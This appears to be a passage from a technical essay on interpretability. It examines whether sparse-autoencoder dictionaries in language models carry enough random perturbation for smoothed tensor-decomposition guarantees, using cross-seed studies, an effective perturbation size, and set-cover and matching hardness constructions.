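A random shift can also be too small to be useful. If the tolerated error at order 5 is proportional to ρ⁵, a shift one tenth the size lowers the tolerated error by a factor of 10⁵. Estimating the tensor accurately enough then takes 10¹⁰ times as many activations.

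### Weaker kinds of randomness

Bhaskara and colleagues chose Gaussian shifts for convenience and expected their analysis to cover other kinds. *Smoothed Analysis of Discrete Tensor Decomposition and Assemblies of Neurons* proved a version for discrete shifts in 2018. Its main application is to assemblies, sets of neurons that fire together for one concept. Each class of neurons has a vector of zeros and ones recording which assemblies it belongs to, and the random perturbation flips each entry with probability q.

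The general condition is that, given all the other entries, the probability that an entry falls within δ of any given value must be at most p. For flipped bits, δ is ½ and p is the larger of q and 1 − q. The theorem's bound on the failure probability is useful only when it is below one, which requires enough flips. For 16,384 vectors with 2,304 entries each, and two copies of each vector in a group, q must be above about 2.7 per cent.

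This condition allows some dependence between entries, but each entry must keep some randomness of its own. A shift confined to a known plane does not meet the condition, because two of its entries usually determine the rest. The paper suggests that perturbation of assemblies "likely occurs naturally in the brain", but this is a conjecture about biology, and gradient descent may not behave the same way.

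*New Tools for Smoothed Analysis* (2024) allows a different kind of dependence. The matrix entries can be polynomials in a smaller set of base variables, as in the Khatri–Rao product D ⊙ D, so a few random numbers determine many entries. In the main theorem, however, every entry of the base matrix still receives independent Gaussian noise, so the atoms shift independently. The dependence comes from building a larger matrix out of them. A corrected version of the paper repairs an error in an earlier proof and withdraws one claimed application.

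Neither extension covers shifts that the atoms share. If the five atoms of a pentagon are fixed combinations of two base vectors and only the base vectors shift, the atoms stay in a plane and s₂ stays 0, however large the shifts are. A milder version would occur if a random shift in a general feature moved all its specific features with it.

### Retraining the SAE and retraining the model

Changing an SAE's random seed shows something different from changing the language model's seed. Peng and colleagues retrained SAEs with different seeds on the same text embeddings. The share of latents with a match in the other run fell from 92 per cent with 512 latents to 55 per cent with 32,768. Any true dictionary behind the embeddings was the same in both runs, so this variation comes from the estimate and gives no information about ρ.

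Retraining the language model from a different seed changes the instance. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine versions of the small language model Pythia-70m, each trained from a different seed. In most layers, an SAE trained on one version reconstructed another's activations worse than predicting their mean would. After a single rotation of the activations, the same SAE explained 85 to 99 per cent of their variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from uniformly random ones.

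Much of the randomness in the initial weights thus seems to remain as a rotation of the whole space. This rotation moves every atom a long way but, like the rotation of the square, leaves all the cosines unchanged, so it does not count towards the effective perturbation size.

McCann's results do not show how much the atoms differ apart from the rotation. In a smaller toy model, an SAE explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. High explained variance after a rotation may therefore show only that the covariances match, which does not determine the individual directions. On Pythia, the same latent's activations on two models had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 after rotation, depending on the layer.

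One of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Matching atoms in SAEs trained separately on the different models had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers, before any rotation. The best match for a given direction among 4,096 random ones in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.16. The atoms may match so closely because the SAEs started from the same weights and many atoms barely moved.

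Comparing cosines directly avoids fitting a rotation. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, did this for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families. For each word, they computed the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. They compared the models' tables of cosines between these directions on a scale where unrelated tables score 0 and proportional ones score 1. Pairs of models from different families averaged 0.78 in late layers, and 0.002 when the words were shuffled.

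Much of this geometry therefore recurs across models with different designs and training data. The remaining differences do not reliably measure randomness, because some of them must come from those designs and data. The directions also represent words, and SAE features may vary more or less across models than word directions do.

### Measuring an effective perturbation size

One could define the effective perturbation size as the size ρ of a random shift that would move an exact arrangement as far from its original position as the observed one is. For an antipodal pair, a shift of size ρ changes the cosine from −1 to about −1/(1 + ρ²), so for small ρ, ρ is roughly √(1 − |cos|). For atoms near a plane, their distance from the best-fitting plane gives a similar estimate.

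| Arrangement | Departure from an exact line or plane | Equivalent ρ | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two antipodal pairs in Bal's toy network | Cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999 | 0.014 and 0.010 | Unequal importance may cause part of it in every run |
| Dense latents in Gemma Scope with antipodality above 0.9 | Cosines between −0.9 and −1 | At most 0.33 | These are the SAE's atoms and may differ from the model's |
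| Twelve months, as predicted from word statistics | At least 37 per cent of the variance outside the main plane | At least 0.77 | The data determine it, so none of it is random |

Bal's network gives the clearest reading because its true features are known, but it has only eight dimensions. The months show the main weakness of this method, which is that distance from a plane measures the margin regardless of what produced it, so a large margin is good for recovery but does not confirm the random-shift model.

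The leave-one-out distance measures the margin for each atom separately. It is the distance from one atom's tensor power to the span of all the others, and it equals

1/√((G_q⁻¹)ᵢᵢ),

so the cosines are enough to compute it. Because every atom gets its own value, the measure could locate a defective group inside a large dictionary. For Bal's two pairs taken alone, the distances at q = 2 are 0.028 and 0.020, or about 2ρ. But an atom perpendicular to all the others has a distance of 1 without any shift, so this measure indicates ρ only for atoms that would otherwise be dependent.

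To isolate the random part, researchers would need several language models trained on the same data with different seeds. They could match features between models, align them with the best overall rotation, and measure how far each atom still moves. They could train several SAEs on each model to estimate and subtract the variation that the SAEs add. They would also have to check that different atoms move independently and that each atom's movements spread over many dimensions. The results from McCann and from Murphy and Brostow cannot be converted into a value of ρ in this sense, so the evidence for language models remains indirect.

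### Do real dictionaries resemble hardness constructions?

If training leaves little random shift, the smoothed theorems do not apply, but real dictionaries are not necessarily worst-case instances. The set-cover proof of hardness uses a dictionary that encodes a combinatorial problem, and such a dictionary can easily pass the Gram test.

For example, let the items in the set-cover construction be the edges of a graph, and let the sets be its triangles. Each atom then has three equal non-zero entries. The vector of all ones has a code with a third as many active atoms as there are edges only if some set of the triangles covers every edge exactly once. Holyer proved in 1981 that deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard. Two different triangles share at most one edge, so no cosine between atoms exceeds 1/3. Each atom's tensor square also has six non-zero entries that are zero in every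 other atom's square, so s₂ is at least √(2/3), or about 0.82. A tensor method could therefore recover this dictionary from suitable data at order 5, although finding the sparsest codes for it is NP-hard. An antipodal pair, by contrast, fails the test at every order even though it encodes no combinatorial problem.

Learned dictionaries can resemble such constructions. Leask and colleagues described how an SAE can merge independent features into atoms such as "blue square". Suppose each atom combines a colour, a shape and a size, and only some combinations have an atom. Choosing atoms that use every colour, shape and size exactly once is three-dimensional matching, a standard NP-hard problem. With only colours and shapes, the problem is ordinary matching, which has fast algorithms.

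The atoms resemble those of a hard instance, but hardness also depends on the inputs. A hard input would have to contain every colour, shape and size at once, while a sentence about one or two objects leaves few combinations to check. In 2,304 dimensions, the triangle construction needs 768 active atoms, while many SAEs use about 50. A construction with larger sets would need fewer active atoms, so sparsity alone does not rule out hard instances.

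Structure in a dictionary is therefore not evidence of this kind of hardness. Better evidence would be activations that have a sparse code that good sparse coding algorithms fail to find. Researchers can test for this on artificial data, where they know the true code, but on a language model they usually cannot tell whether the algorithm missed a sparse code or none exists.
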